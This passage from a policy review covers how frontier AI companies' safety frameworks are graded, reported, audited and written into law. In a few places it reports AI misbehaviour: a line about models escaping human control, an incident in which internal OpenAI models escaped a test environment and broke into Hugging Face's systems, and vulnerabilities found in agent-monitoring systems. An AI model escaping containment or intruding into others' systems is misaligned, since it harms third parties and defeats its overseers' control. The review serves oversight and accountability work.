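- Loss of control: If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the chance.

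The companies' reasoning is understandable, since safeguards cost money and may slow down a release. But if each company responds to the others in this way, the least careful one sets the standard for everybody. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* contains a similar warning, that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. A grader using the rubric would have good reason to lower the credibility grade for such a clause, because the framework's protection would depend on companies it does not bind.

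### What outside graders have found

Nobody appears to have applied the rubric to a real framework. Alaga and colleagues give sample grades only for five hypothetical frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues describe the rubric as a proposal without an application. They work with SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and graded twelve frameworks using more detailed criteria.

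Their 65 weighted criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed them. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, along with suggestions for improvement. Alaga and colleagues admit that their own rubric does not offer such suggestions.

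Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, while the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, so a low score does not mean that a company is unusually careless. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had for each criterion. This suggests that most companies could promise much more than they do, especially on governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%.

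That conclusion assumes the best promises are realistic. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. A company with less capable models may find it easy to make an ambitious promise it does not expect to have to keep. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third with 24%, write its framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than companies' safety frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts weighed the indicators as they saw fit, gave letter grades and could add written reasons. The institute then averaged the grades. This method resembles the survey that Alaga and colleagues propose, but the panel is smaller. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

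One of the six areas was safety frameworks. Both sets of graders assessed the following five companies:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that other graders rated Google DeepMind more highly, and they attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments. Google DeepMind uses more discretionary language, such as a promise to update a safety argument "if deemed necessary". The agreement on the other companies is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and used its evidence, although the institute's own panel did the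 scoring.

The graders also worked from different versions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored an Anthropic policy that still contained a promise to pause unilaterally. The institute's panel graded the company after it had dropped that promise, and one reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments, and Anthropic still received the highest grade in this area.

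Public grades have so far shown little sign of starting the "race to the top" that Alaga and colleagues hoped for. The institute had graded eight of the nine companies in its previous edition, in winter 2025. Four of those eight received lower overall grades in the new edition, and only Meta received a higher one. For the first time since the first edition, xAI, whose grade fell from D to F, did not return the institute's questionnaire. The comparison is imperfect because the new edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use and had one new reviewer.

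### Objections to the grades

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that different graders may give the same framework different grades, and they expect the middle grades to be especially hard to tell apart. For example, a D describes an effort "not commensurate" with the stakes, and an E describes one that is "clearly not commensurate". Converting a numerical score to a letter can also produce inconsistencies. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

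Alaga and colleagues reply that the vagueness is partly deliberate, because it may be hard to specify exactly what a good framework contains. They invite others to develop indicators that are easier to assess. Stelling and colleagues did so, but their criteria check only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but a framework can meet their criteria without being credible, because credibility depends on whether its measures would work.

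Two social science terms that Kasirzadeh uses, reliability and validity, describe this trade-off. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Detailed checklists probably make grades more reliable, while expert judgement is more likely to capture whether a framework would prevent a catastrophe.

Expert judgement is also scarce, which Alaga and colleagues regard as unavoidable. The field is small enough that one of the institute's seven reviewers, Robert Trager, also has a post at GovAI, where the rubric's authors worked. Publishing the reasons for each score helps, because readers who lack the expertise to grade a framework may still spot a weak argument.

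A more serious objection is that a good document may conceal bad conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model report. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the specific thresholds for cyberattack abilities in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them. A company can also take more care than it discloses. Stelling and colleagues answer that companies should publish the practices on their list, so a low score still indicates a failure of accountability.

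Alaga and colleagues designed the adherence criteria to assess companies' conduct, but public documents contain little of the evidence needed to apply them. The institute sought more evidence through its questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. It could not verify their answers and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

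## Disclosure, independent audits and legal backing

Graders who work from public documents depend on what companies choose to publish. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists what a model report should contain so that outsiders can interpret a company's tests. The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other areas, such as cybersecurity.

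### What STREAM asks for

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and the method of marking |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The safeguards that were active during the test |
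| Model performance | 3 | The average score, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The scores of human experts, and who they were |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet them all. For example, a developer describes its human graders if people marked the answers, and its grading model if software did.

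A report earns 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. For example, a developer that reports an average score of 47% with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 52% earns half a point for uncertainty, or the full point if it also states how many times it ran the test. Everything must appear in the model report itself, so the developer has to repeat human experts' scores even if the benchmark's creators published them in their own paper.

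Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the pathogen in a test question. A developer can leave them out without losing points if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides a statement about them for the model report. Readers can then rely on the independent party's word as well as the developer's.

STREAM assesses how well a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is. A developer that tested its model with a few easy questions could score well by describing them fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The disclosure would still be useful, because readers could see that the test was too easy.

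### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues had helped to write STREAM, but they invited each company to dispute their judgements before finalising them.

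The totals cover 23 criteria. Across all the reports, 16 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. Accounts of individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI's account of its open-ended laboratory protocol test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, while its account of a test with long-form questions about biological risk met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Each company could improve its reports considerably by copying what the others already do.

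Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creator, SecureBio, later ran a version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

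Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, though, because the experts took the harder version of the test.

None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. An example question should be the easiest of these to add. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, also recommends including one, with hazardous details removed, in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

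Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and some other companies had published none for their flagship models, so the industry as a whole probably did worse than these reports. They did have the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compares STREAM with several other documentation standards. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM.

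### Compliance reviews

Even an excellent model report does not show whether the company did everything else its safety framework requires. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent reviewer check this. Their paper, largely from GovAI, works out in detail what the grading rubric calls an implementation audit. They treat judging whether the framework itself is any good as a separate "adequacy review".

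No existing type of firm is an ideal reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, which would cost more to set up and could blur who is responsible for the result. They offer companies three levels of ambition:

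| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents such as organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical sources such as code and monitoring systems |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
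| If the company falls short | No delay | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

At every level, the company commissions the review and decides how to respond. Unlike a mutual auditor, the reviewer could not order a pause.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance because staff tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. The evidence for both effects comes from other industries. Reviews would also show competitors whether a company's safeguards are real, which matters because several frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's.

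Vague promises limit what a reviewer can find. If a company writes that it "may" consult outside experts, it complies whether it consults them or not. In a 2025 paper, Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies state the conditions that would trigger a consultation. Employees may also stay silent because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a product launch, so the paper recommends anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning reviews when the paper came out.

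### METR's pilot and embedded assessors

The nearest thing to an industry-wide audit so far is a pilot that METR ran in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public details could be published, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, unlike in some of METR's earlier work.

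METR says it did not design the pilot for robust accountability. A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether any did. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR was fairly reluctant to contest redactions because it needs good relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

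The pilot shows that METR, the only candidate for mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett suggested in 2023, can examine several competitors in the same period. But METR had access only because each company consented, and it had no authority to stop any company's work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms for evaluators to work inside a company with staff-like access, an arrangement Anthropic plans to adopt. Evaluators have tried this twice on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

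That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

The terms Charnock and colleagues recommend would fix several weaknesses of METR's pilot. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to explain why. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and eventually, if the company's own governance failed,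 to a government body. OpenAI's chief executive has since made a promise similar to Anthropic's, but so far neither company has any obligation to host evaluators beyond these promises.

### The record on voluntary promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

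A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because the researchers used public evidence and companies have good reasons to keep security measures private. An auditor could tell whether a company is quietly protecting its model weights, but the public cannot.

Most of the companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul have published one, but several have since weakened their promises to pause.

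### From GovAI's proposals to law

Alaga and colleagues want governments to make the final judgement about safety frameworks, and two GovAI papers describe how regulators could prepare for that role. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls for a process to set safety standards, for registration and reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and for a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe, and closely supervising how companies apply them. More detailed rules would follow as practices mature.

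These papers and Alaga's agree that developers need outside scrutiny backed by public authority. This is unsurprising, because Schuett and Anderljung also co-wrote the rubric. Alaga's papers add practical detail. A regulator could use the rubric's questions to apply a broad principle, and STREAM is close to a finished rule on reporting. The pausing paper describes what should happen after a model fails a test, including at other companies.

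Legislators have since adopted parts of this programme:

| Law | Publication | Incident reports | Outside checks | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Within 15 days | No required audit | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and transparency reports | Within 72 hours | No required audit | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
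| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Within 72 hours | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Fines of up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Mainly documentation for regulators | Without undue delay | External evaluation under a code of practice, with exceptions | Fines, and power to restrict or withdraw a model |

The state laws turn a company's own promises into legal duties. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and section 22757.15 lets the state's Attorney General seek a penalty if they do not. According to DLA Piper (2026), the laws of New York and Illinois are very similar, apart from the Illinois audit.

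Each company still writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Illinois requires a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its framework. That should make it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, but a company can still weaken one if it publishes its reasons.

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.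 It also sends the redacted copy to state officials, so the people who enforce the law may not see everything the auditor found.

Illinois has in effect made the compliance review compulsory but left each company to judge whether its safety commitments are adequate. The state's definition of catastrophe is much broader than the rubric's and includes any incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a developer with more efficient methods might build an equally dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

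The EU gives its regulator the strongest powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power is the closest to the legally required version of coordinated pausing, but an order against one company would not make its competitors stop similar work.

The EU's code of practice also provides for external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, for models already proven comparably safe and for companies that cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do these evaluations.

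### Objections to audits and regulation

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) doubts that auditors will be independent, because they would be paid by the firms they assess, much as credit-rating agencies are. Illinois bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund instead.

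Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors for its growth, yet METR held back in places to preserve its relationships with companies. A legal right of access would probably protect an auditor's independence more than a new source of funding, because a company could not respond to criticism by withdrawing access. Evaluators can also protect themselves somewhat by publishing separately, as SecureBio has done with some of its tests of unreleased models.

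Auditors could also leak secrets or give thieves another way to steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers many kinds of third parties, so it provides little evidence of how often auditors are to blame. Banks and cloud providers already manage the risk by logging which files reviewers open and limiting each person's access. Illinois lets developers keep auditors on their premises and restrict note-taking, but an uncooperative company could also use these protections to slow an audit. The Daily Herald reports that concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on protecting proprietary information.

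False assurance is harder to prevent. A reviewer may miss a violation or overlook one to keep a client, and the public then trusts the company too much. Homewood and colleagues recommend using several reviewers and avoiding firms that sell the company other services. These measures reduce mistakes, but a company with a weak framework could still pass even a flawless audit.

Stout's broader objection is that lawmakers focus on whole AI systems, while Stout thinks the danger comes from particular capabilities and who can use them. Stout wants governments to write clear rules against specific misuse and perhaps monitor access to the most sensitive capabilities, and argues that licensing a few verifiers to oversee whole systems could slow the spread of AI tools for defence. Controls on customers' access would help against misuse, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into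 Hugging Face during internal testing.

The state laws are also much milder than the licensing scheme Stout criticises. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The worry about acting too early applies more to detailed technical rules, which could lock in testing methods that soon become obsolete. *From Principles to Rules* starts with broad principles partly for this reason, and McCaslin and colleagues expect to keep revising STREAM. Broad principles are easier to keep current, but they work only if the regulator has enough expertise to judge how companies interpret them.
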